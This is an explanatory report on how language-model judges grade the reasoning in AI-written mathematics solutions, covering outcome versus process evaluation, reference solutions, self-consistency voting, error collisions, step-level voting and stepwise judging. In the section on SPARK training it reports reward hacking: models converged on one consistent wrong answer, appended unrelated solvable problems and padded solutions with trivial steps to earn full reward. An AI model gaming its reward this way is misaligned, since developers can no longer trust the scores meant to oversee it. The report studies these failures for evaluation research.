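# Judging the reasoning in mathematical solutions by AI models, with and without a reference solution

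## What is judged, and what the judge is given

Large language models now write solutions to mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad proofs. Developers need to assess these solutions to compare models, pick the best of several attempts, and decide which attempts to train a model on. Expert graders are accurate but slow and expensive, so language models do much of the grading. In this report, a judge is a language model asked to grade or compare solutions.

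Outcome evaluation judges only the final answer, while process evaluation judges the reasoning that leads to it, either step by step or as a whole. Outcome evaluation is easy to automate. A program extracts the final answer, standardizes its format so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same, and compares it with the reference answer, which is known to be correct. Most research still relies on this method, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026). Reasoning is harder to check against a reference because correct worked steps are scarce and expensive to produce, and a hard problem has too many valid routes for anyone to write them all down.

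A small problem makes the difference concrete. How many diagonals has a convex octagon? (A diagonal joins two vertices that are not neighbours.) Suppose four solutions come in:

- Solution A counts the pairs of vertices, 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28, and removes the 8 pairs that form sides. That leaves 20.
- Solution B observes that 5 diagonals leave each of the 8 vertices. Since 8 × 5 counts every diagonal from both ends, it halves 40 and gets 20.
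- Solution C states that the number of diagonals is the number of ways to choose 3 things from 6, which is 20.
- Solution D multiplies 8 by 5, forgets to halve, and answers 40.

Solution A will serve as the reference solution, a correct worked solution that graders compare other solutions against (many papers call it a gold solution). Outcome evaluation passes A, B and C and fails D. But C contains no argument. It correctly calculates the number of ways to choose three things from six, but nothing about an octagon calls for that calculation. D makes one slip in otherwise sound work, and most teachers would give it more marks than C.

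### How often a right answer hides bad reasoning

Solutions like C are common enough to matter, though how common depends on what counts as bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the students found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. Of the 117 right answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning.

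Those two models date from early 2025. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven mostly newer models in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for shortcuts: a guess that happens to fit, a pattern extrapolated from a few cases, or a numerical search in place of a derivation. They found shortcuts in 8.2% of the credited answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on this measure, and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older, weaker model included for comparison. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. A panel of language models detected the shortcuts. It missed 39% of those in a set labelled by human experts, so Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

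However, a shortcut is not always a logical error. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues still count the solution as a shortcut, because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. They are careful not to penalise a method merely for differing from the reference solution, so they would penalise C but not B.

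A stricter definition of an error gives a much lower count. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and labelled the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 of them. The other 22 errors were in side remarks or in exploratory attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or were numerical slips too small to change the result. Their rules did not treat an omitted proof as a false step, whereas Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from what came before, with no gaps. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results, along with the change of subject and the newer models.

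*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of judging the reasoning and judging only the outcome, concluded that final answers are an adequate measure where users can check them quickly and reliably. Proofs often can't be judged this way. A proof problem may have no final answer to compare, as Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, and where it has one, a proof that reaches it can still contain serious errors.

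Process evaluation is limited to judging the written work. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a valid trace, whose steps are correct, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A model could recall "20" from its training data and then write out Solution A without having used it to reach the answer. The solution would still be valid, and a grader would be right to give it full marks. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention, such as altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

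### What the judge may see

Every judge sees the problem and the solution, and in blind grading it sees nothing else. Ma and colleagues compared four ways of grading proofs: blind grading, adding a reference solution, adding a marking scheme (a problem-specific list of what earns or loses points), and adding both. A fifth option, not in their comparison, is to add only the correct final answer.

| What the judge also receives | For the octagon | Family |
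|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Reference-free |
| The reference answer | "20" | Between the two |
| A reference solution | Solution A | Reference-dependent |
| A marking scheme | Points for a correct count, points for removing the excess | Reference-dependent |
| A reference solution and a marking scheme | Both of the above | Reference-dependent |

Reference-free methods use neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme for the problem. In some, a judge checks the steps directly. Others sample many solutions and trust the most common final answer, which is called self-consistency. Still others compare solutions two at a time and report a solution's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Reference-dependent methods use a reference solution or a marking scheme derived from one. Human graders often use a reference too. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of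 graded proofs by AI models, the grading screen showed the experts a reference solution whenever one existed.

A judge given only the reference answer belongs to neither family, because it knows the correct final answer but has no worked solution to follow. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight judges to find errors in the physics solutions, first without the certified answer and then with it. Where the final answer was wrong, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions once they knew the right one. Where flawed reasoning had led to a right answer, the catch rate fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance in a set of 24 solutions. In octagon terms, knowing the reference answer lets a judge identify D at once but doesn't help with C.

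Yeadon and colleagues measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of flawless ones that it passes. The judges averaged 0.796 when given the reference answer, up from 0.637 without it. But a rule that flags a solution exactly when its answer differs from the reference scores 0.888 on the same data without reading the working. A high score from a judge that knows the answer is therefore weak evidence that the judge can follow an argument.

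Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, object to scoring a solution by its similarity to a single reference, because many valid routes lead to the same answer. B, for example, is correct but shares almost no steps with A. A grader that looks in B for A's count of 28 pairs and subtraction of 8 will find neither, and may mark B down. References can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

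### What makes a step good

To judge reasoning in parts, an evaluator must first split it into steps, usually at sentences or line breaks, and then choose criteria for judging each step. Papers use widely varying terms for these criteria. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) groups them into four properties.

A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the problem. A step that gives the octagon nine vertices is ungrounded. A step is valid if its calculation is right and its conclusion follows from what comes before it. D's last step, from "5 diagonals leave each of 8 vertices" to "there are 40 diagonals", is invalid.

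A step is coherent if the earlier steps have prepared the reader for it. Suppose Solution A opened with "subtract 8 from 28" and never mentioned pairs of vertices. The subtraction would be correct, and a patient reader could work out where 28 came from, so the step would be valid but incoherent. Many papers treat coherence as part of validity. Lee and Hockenmaier separate the two because coherence depends on what a reader needs to be told, and people disagree about that. For example, annotators of the same science explanations have disagreed about whether a trivial linking step was necessary.

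The last property is utility, or whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. A valid step that doesn't help is redundant. For example, "The interior angles of an octagon add up to 1,080 degrees" is true but doesn't help to count the octagon's diagonals. Xia and colleagues base their scoring on this distinction. They label a step positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative if it is wrong. A solution's validity score is the lowest validity score among its steps, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

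A step's utility can be defined in two ways, and these can conflict. A step can count as useful if it is part of a correct solution, or if it makes the right answer likely to follow. An evaluator can estimate that likelihood by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the reference answer. This method is cheap and needs no human labels, but it gives a high score to C's irrelevant step, "choose 3 from 6", because that step leads straight to 20. Anyone who uses a step score should find out which definition it follows, because a score based on final answers can, like outcome evaluation, reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

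### Measuring agreement with human graders

The usual test of a judge is how closely its grades match those of human experts. Ma and colleagues use the olympiad scale of 0 to 7 points and report, among others, three simple measures. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's grade and the human's. Bias is the average of the judge's grade minus the human's, so a positive value means the judge is too generous. The share within one point is the proportion of solutions on which the two grades differ by at most one point.

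Take some invented grades for three of the octagon solutions:

| Solution | Human grade | Judge's grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The mean absolute error is (1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 1.67 points. The bias is (−1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = +1 point. The share within one point is two thirds. The bias is smaller than the mean absolute error because the harsh grade for B partly cancels the generous grades for the other two. In real data, the cancelling can be almost complete. One of the judges that Ma and colleagues tested had a bias of −0.008 and a mean absolute error of 0.964.

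The fourth measure, quadratic weighted kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, give it as

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (K − 1)².

K is the number of possible grades, which is 8 on a scale from 0 to 7. Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions that received grade i from the human and grade j from the judge. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two graded independently, which is the human's share of grade i times the judge's share of grade j. The weight w counts large misses more heavily, so a one-point miss weighs 1/49 and a three-point miss weighs 9/49. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative value. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), values above 0.70 generally count as acceptable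 in automated essay scoring, and values above 0.80 as strong. These thresholds are only a rough guide for mathematical proofs.

The choice of measure can change which of two graders ranks higher. Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade contest solutions in a single pass without a reference, and 31.7% of its grades fell within one point of the human grade. Giving every solution the most common grade would have put 56% within one point. The model does better by kappa, scoring 0.359, while a grader that always awards the same grade scores 0 by the formula. Kappa can mislead too when most solutions deserve the same grade, because chance agreement is then high and even a judge that nearly always matches the human can get a low value.

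Correlation is also common in this literature. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that it measures only association and can be high even when the grades are far apart. For example, a judge that gave every solution exactly two points too many would correlate perfectly with the human. Conversely, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), judges that lost access to the marking scheme still placed most attempts within about a point of the reference grade but became much worse at ranking them.

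Human grades are an imperfect standard. When Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade the same proof, the grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. People agree less on where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but 43% of the time on which step contained the first one.

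## Judging by agreement among many samples

Self-consistency selects the most common final answer among many samples and needs neither a reference answer nor a judge. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to improve a model's answers. Many developers now also use the level of agreement to judge how far to trust an answer.

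### How the vote works

A language model chooses each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same problem can produce a different solution each time. The evaluator samples m solutions, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each, and picks the most common one:

a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), with i running from 1 to m.

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. The agreement is that answer's share of the m votes.

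Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several sound routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Sound solutions should then agree with each other more often than unsound ones. Voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

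The vote depends only on final answers, so it is at most indirect evidence about reasoning. Suppose the four octagon solutions are samples from one model. The answer 20 beats 40 by three votes to one, so passing every solution that ends in the winning answer credits C alongside A and B, just as outcome evaluation does. Self-consistency is in effect outcome evaluation with an estimated reference answer. Unlike ordinary outcome evaluation, it can also go wrong because the estimate is false.

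The original paper contains a small real example of C's problem. The question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled solution compared the populations of the Georgia and New York cities and correctly answered no. Both of its figures were inexact, but the vote counted the solution like any other.

Human graders have since found the same thing in mathematics. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions with right answers and mark those with a logical, conceptual or calculation error or an unjustified jump. One method they tested was weighted self-consistency, in which a trained model scores each solution and the answer with the highest total score wins. They then read the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer. Some right answers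 still came from flawed reasoning, and drawing more samples did not fix the problem.

The method also needs answers that a program can match and count, such as a final "20". Two proofs of the same theorem almost never match word for word, so basic self-consistency can't help with proofs.

### When wrong answers coincide

A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong, provided that the errors scatter. Suppose a model solves the octagon problem eight times and gets 20 only three times. Whether the vote recovers the right answer depends on the other five:

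| The eight answers | Result of the vote | Collision index |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 16, 24, 28, 40, 48 | 20 wins with 3 votes; no other answer has more than 1 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 28, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 wins by 4 votes to 3 | 0.6 |

The second row is quite plausible. Forgetting to halve is a natural slip, and every sample that makes it arrives at 40.

The collision index in the last column measures how strongly the errors coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, defines it for a single problem as

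collision index = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. It is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. In the first row every wrong answer occurs once, so each term is 1 × 0 and the index is 0. In the second row, 40 contributes 4 × 3 = 12 and 28 contributes 1 × 0 = 0. Dividing by 5 × 4 = 20 gives 0.6.

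A high index can make the vote wrong only when the right answer lacks a majority. If five of eight samples correctly answered 20 and the other three all answered 40, the index would be 1, its highest value, but the vote would still be right. So an evaluator needs to know both how often wrong answers match and how often a model gets most of its samples wrong.

### What reasoning modes do to the vote

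Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before writing a solution. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one reveals little about the effect of this mode, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning mode the user can switch on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. He ran these and four other models on 1,171 problems from five test sets, drawing eight samples per problem, for 74,944 samples in all.

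Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Test set | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
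| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The values are average collision indices. If the mode had no effect, ten results in the same direction would turn up about once in 1,000 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the ten comparisons come from only two models. Several of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the result is persuasive because all ten go in the same direction.

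A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and those it still makes are on harder problems, so the two averages cover different problems. Hard problems may have more tempting wrong answers, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two wrong samples. This left too few problems to use in one of the ten comparisons. The other nine all still showed an increase, typically of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before.

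The multiple-choice sets have much higher indices than AIME, partly because of their format. A four-option question has only three wrong options, so even errors spread evenly across them would coincide a third of the time, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Multiple-choice results therefore tend to make voting look worse than it would on mathematics problems with open answers.

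Turning reasoning on also helps the vote by reducing the share of problems on which few samples are right. Althoubi counted the problems on which at most three of the eight samples were right. The vote is at risk on these problems, since it almost never overturned a right answer that most samples shared. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The drop was largest in competition mathematics, where the share for Qwen3-8B on AIME fell from 79.8% to 17.0%.

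These two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The second gain is smaller, but the model had less room to improve. Across the eight model settings that Althoubi tested (each Qwen3 model counts twice), voting achieved about a quarter of the available improvement on MATH-500 whether or not the model reasoned at length. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, but when most of a reasoning model's samples for a problem are wrong, they are more likely to share the same wrong answer.

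Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that look more reliable, using signals such as the probability the model gave its answer, the length of the solution, and the number of hedging words like "maybe". None was significantly better than a plain vote with any of the eight model settings on any of the five test sets (280 combinations in all). Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

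Some signals also changed meaning depending on whether reasoning was on. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a high probability on the answer suggested it was right when reasoning was off and wrong when reasoning was on. Wang, Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that weighting samples by their probability was no better than counting them equally. Althoubi's result doesn't cover methods that discard unreliable samples before voting.

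### How far high agreement can be trusted

Voting can improve accuracy on average even when agreement is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right. Three studies from 2026 tested how well high agreement predicts a right answer, but only one of them covers mathematics, and only in part.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The participants drew 50 samples per problem, using science problems from GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems from AIME. Agreement among the samples correlated with whether the majority answer was right on both tests, more strongly on AIME. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

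The most striking failure was on GPQA's science questions. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its samples agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but it was no more accurate. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the mini model's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases, which suggests that its samples had partly been agreeing on a position in the list. This can't happen on AIME, which has no answer options, and confident errors there were often spread across different wrong numbers.

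GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Ding did not test reasoning models in the main study. Althoubi's newer results are more favourable to agreement, at least in mathematics. He measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the Qwen3 models, the figure was between 92% and 96% on MATH-500 and between 81% and 89% on the other four test sets combined. Agreement can therefore rank answers well overall and still place some wrong answers at the top.

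In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) looked at individual problems instead of averages. The study drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models without a reasoning mode, using all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, which cover biology, chemistry and physics. Voting over 64 samples was less likely to give the right answer than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

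The octagon shows how this happens. In the second row of the earlier table, a sample picked at random is right three times in eight, but the vote is wrong. Drawing more samples from the same distribution only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Average accuracy still rose slightly in Bahuguna's study, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose sharply on a minority of questions. Both models were weak on these questions, and Llama barely beat the 25% expected from guessing, so the rates probably don't apply to a strong model on mathematics problems.

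Bahuguna also tested whether agreement could identify the questions on which voting helps. The rule was to draw eight samples, accept the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise vote over 64. For Qwen, this gave an accuracy of 36.8%, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64. The rule used fewer samples, about 40 per question on average. Ding found that stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Agreement seems more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for deciding which answer to trust.

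Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can repeat the errors they do make more consistently. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Unlike in self-consistency, they mostly altered the question, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering its options. They then scored how consistent the answers were across the original and three variants, from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8, the level at which a typical filter would accept them. In 77.7% of these accepted errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Raising the threshold to perfect consistency removed few of them.

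Most of the questions were multiple choice, but one of the four sets, FinQA, asks for numerical answers calculated from financial tables. It is the closest of the four to mathematics and had the highest proportion of confident errors: 271 of its 327 wrong answers, or 83%, were above the threshold. An open answer format evidently doesn't guarantee that errors will scatter. The AIME results point the other way, and the studies differ in models, methods and subject, so it remains uncertain how often strong models make confident errors on hard mathematics.

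Asking a second model is a limited safeguard because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they shared, about 3.5 times the number that Zhang and colleagues expected from independent errors. Ding found the same tendency in a small comparison on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, where chance would predict about 5. Some of those questions may have faulty official answers, in which case two models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong.

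In the finance data, filtering by consistency still cut the error rate from 8.7% overall to 5.8% among the 89.7% of answers it accepted. About a third of the rejected answers were wrong. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to send an answer to a human or a stronger check, but high agreement is a weaker reason to skip further checking, because most of the errors are in the accepted group.

All these audits scored final answers against a reference answer. Even where agreement reliably indicated a correct answer, the audits did not show that it indicated a sound argument.

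### Voting on steps instead of answers

The same idea can apply to judgments about reasoning. An evaluator can have a judge check one solution many times and count its verdicts on each step, instead of solving the problem many times and counting answers. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

They had one model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A second model, the verifier, then checked each solution 16 times without a reference, marking every step correct or incorrect. The verdict on step i was the majority of the 16:

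vᵢ* = argmaxᵥ Σⱼ 1(vᵢⱼ = v), with j running from 1 to 16.

Here vᵢⱼ is the verdict on step i in check j, and v is either "correct" or "incorrect". The formula is the same as for self-consistency, except that the votes are verdicts on a step. For each solution, one check whose verdicts matched the majority on every step became a training example.

Voting on steps can distinguish C from A and B. A verifier that checks the justification for each step can reject C's claim that an octagon has as many diagonals as there are ways to choose 3 things from 6, even though 20 is the right answer. It can also approve D's observation that 5 diagonals leave each of the 8 vertices and reject only the conclusion D draws from it. B is not penalized for its unusual method, because the verifier does not compare it with another solution.

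Rahman and colleagues tested the trained models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

| How the verifier produced the training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check, no reference | 63.9 |
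| Verifier also given the reference answer | 66.4 |
| 16 checks, majority on the overall verdict | 66.6 |
| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 |

Voting on each step gave better labels than a single check, and slightly better ones than showing the verifier the right answer. Models trained to explain each verdict also scored higher with labels from voting (65.7) than with labels made using the reference answer (63.2). This is encouraging for problems with no known answer, but it doesn't show that a reference is unnecessary. The scores measure the models trained on the labels, not the accuracy of the votes. The verifier in the comparison saw only the reference answer, not a worked solution, and no version combined the answer with step-by-step voting.

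Repeated checks remove only some kinds of error. Suppose a verifier checks a solution 16 times, independently, and the majority decides. If each check has a 70% chance of catching a certain flaw, at least 9 of the 16 will catch it about 93% of the time. If the flaw is subtler and each check has only a 40% chance, a majority will catch it about 14% of the time, which is worse than a single check. This is the collision problem with missed flaws in place of wrong answers. Averaging several runs of one grader has the same limit.

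Using different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, because the judges tended to make the same errors. The panel was barely better than its best member, and sometimes worse. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies a similar risk in fact-checking, where several judges can approve the same false statement. Its remedy is to check the riskiest approvals against outside evidence. Neither result is specific to mathematics, but a flawed step that convinces one model could easily convince others.

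Agreement becomes even less reliable when a model is trained to produce it. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its final answer matched the majority of its own 16 solutions. For a while it improved about as fast as a model rewarded for matching the reference answer. After 150 training steps its performance collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

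Using the trained process reward model for the reward worked better. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% for one trained with reference answers. But models also learned to exploit this reward. Without strict format rules, they learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward model gave them full marks for it. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, they added trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

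## Checking steps without a reference solution

Voting on steps helps only if each check can usually tell a sound step from a flawed one. Without a reference solution, a judge has to follow the argument using only the problem and the solution being judged.

### From steps to a verdict

The basic procedure has four parts:

1. Split the solution into steps.
2. Show the judge the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question.
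3. Ask whether the step is correct, as a yes or no or as a score from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat for every step and combine the results into a verdict on the solution.

Many evaluators save time by showing the judge the whole solution and asking for all the verdicts at once.

Line breaks are an unreliable guide for splitting a solution into steps, because models use them inconsistently. One solution may have a dozen short fragments and another two dense paragraphs. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between logically complete steps. They then discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) goes further and has a model rewrite the proof into modules, which a judge then checks one by one.

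The method for combining the verdicts can determine which solution ranks higher. Suppose a judge gives each step a probability of being correct. In the invented scores below, Solution A has ten small steps.

| Solution | Step scores | First step below 0.5 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in ten steps | 0.9 each | None | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.4, 0.95 | Step 1 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Step 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

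The product is the probability that every step is correct if errors are independent. It penalizes longer solutions, and here it ranks the sound Solution A below C. The minimum avoids this, but it treats a solution with one doubtful step the same as one with five. Finding the first step that scores below a threshold shows where the trouble starts, but the result depends on the threshold. C would pass with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

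Evaluators also disagree about how to judge the steps after an error. Suppose D continued, "Adding the 8 sides gives 48 line segments." The addition is right, but the 40 it starts from is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the first error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the first error is often a harmless slip and the real failure comes later. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

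Some models find the first error in a solution better when asked for a verdict on every step than when asked for the first error directly. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts, taking the first step labelled "incorrect" as the first error. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker model, from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a strong judge check each step more closely, and advise testing both prompts on the judge being used.

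### From similarity to validity

Early automatic methods computed scores instead of asking a judge for a verdict. ROSCOE, a set of measures from 2022, turns text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and scores a solution partly by how closely its steps match the problem. Some of its measures also require a reference solution. ReCEval, from 2023, uses a trained model to estimate whether a step's conclusion follows from its premises (entailment) and whether it contradicts earlier steps.

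Similarity is a poor guide to mathematical validity. "8 × 5 = 40, so there are 40 diagonals" and "8 × 5 = 40, so there are 20 diagonals" are nearly the same text, but only one of them belongs in a correct solution. Xia and colleagues tested two groups of ROSCOE measures on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. Sound solutions scored higher than flawed ones in 57.5% of comparisons with one group of measures and 49.6% with the other, where guessing would give 50%.

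The best version of their own evaluator, ReasonEval, reached 90.8%. ReasonEval is a language model that they trained to estimate how likely each step is to be positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no help) or negative (wrong). Two scores follow:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

The true but pointless remark that an octagon's angles add up to 1,080 degrees might get probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, giving it a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.80. A solution's overall scores are the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps. Redundancy proved much harder to detect. No version of ReasonEval correctly ranked solutions with and without redundant steps more than 65.6% of the time, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the concept's ambiguity.

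### Hiding the later steps

A judge that sees a whole solution may let the ending influence its view of the beginning. When it reads C's claim about choosing 3 things from 6, it can already see that the next line reaches 20, which it may recognize as the right answer. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, call this hindsight bias. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), hides everything after the step in question. The verdict on step k is

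Eval(step k | Q, step 1, …, step k − 1),

where Q is the problem. A ten-step solution therefore takes ten separate judgments, each with one more step in view.

CaSE focuses on the relevance and coherence of each step. A step is relevant if it fits the problem and addresses something the solution needs, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. Relevance here combines what Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness and utility, and coherence is close to what they call validity.

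To test CaSE, Do and colleagues took 100 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 100 to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Half of the solutions in each group were flawed. Mathematics teachers labelled every step for relevance and coherence, and the correctness labels came from earlier datasets. Seven language models then judged the steps, either with CaSE or by looking at the whole solution.

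The largest gains were in judging correctness. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 92.9% on the GSM8K steps and from 80.4% to 93.1% on the MATH steps. However, accuracy can overstate a judge's ability, because most steps are correct and a judge that flags fewer steps as flawed will score higher. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the MATH steps rose from 84.0% to 95.9%, but its macro-F1, which gives correct and flawed steps equal weight, fell from 0.823 to 0.806.

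On relevance and coherence, the properties CaSE was designed for, the larger models improved only slightly, and some results got worse. The smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved most overall, which fits the idea that weaker judges are more easily swayed by later steps.

Hiding the later steps can also make a useful step look irrelevant. A judge may dismiss "there are 28 pairs of vertices" if it can't see that Solution A subtracts the sides next. Long proofs often introduce a quantity well before they use it. A strict focus on single steps can cause errors even when the judge sees the whole proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tried three grading prompts on olympiad proofs. The strict step-by-step prompt made judges reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's performance dropped by 27.3%. The researchers suspect that the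 judges missed larger structures in the proofs that resolved apparent local problems.

### Process reward models and their labels

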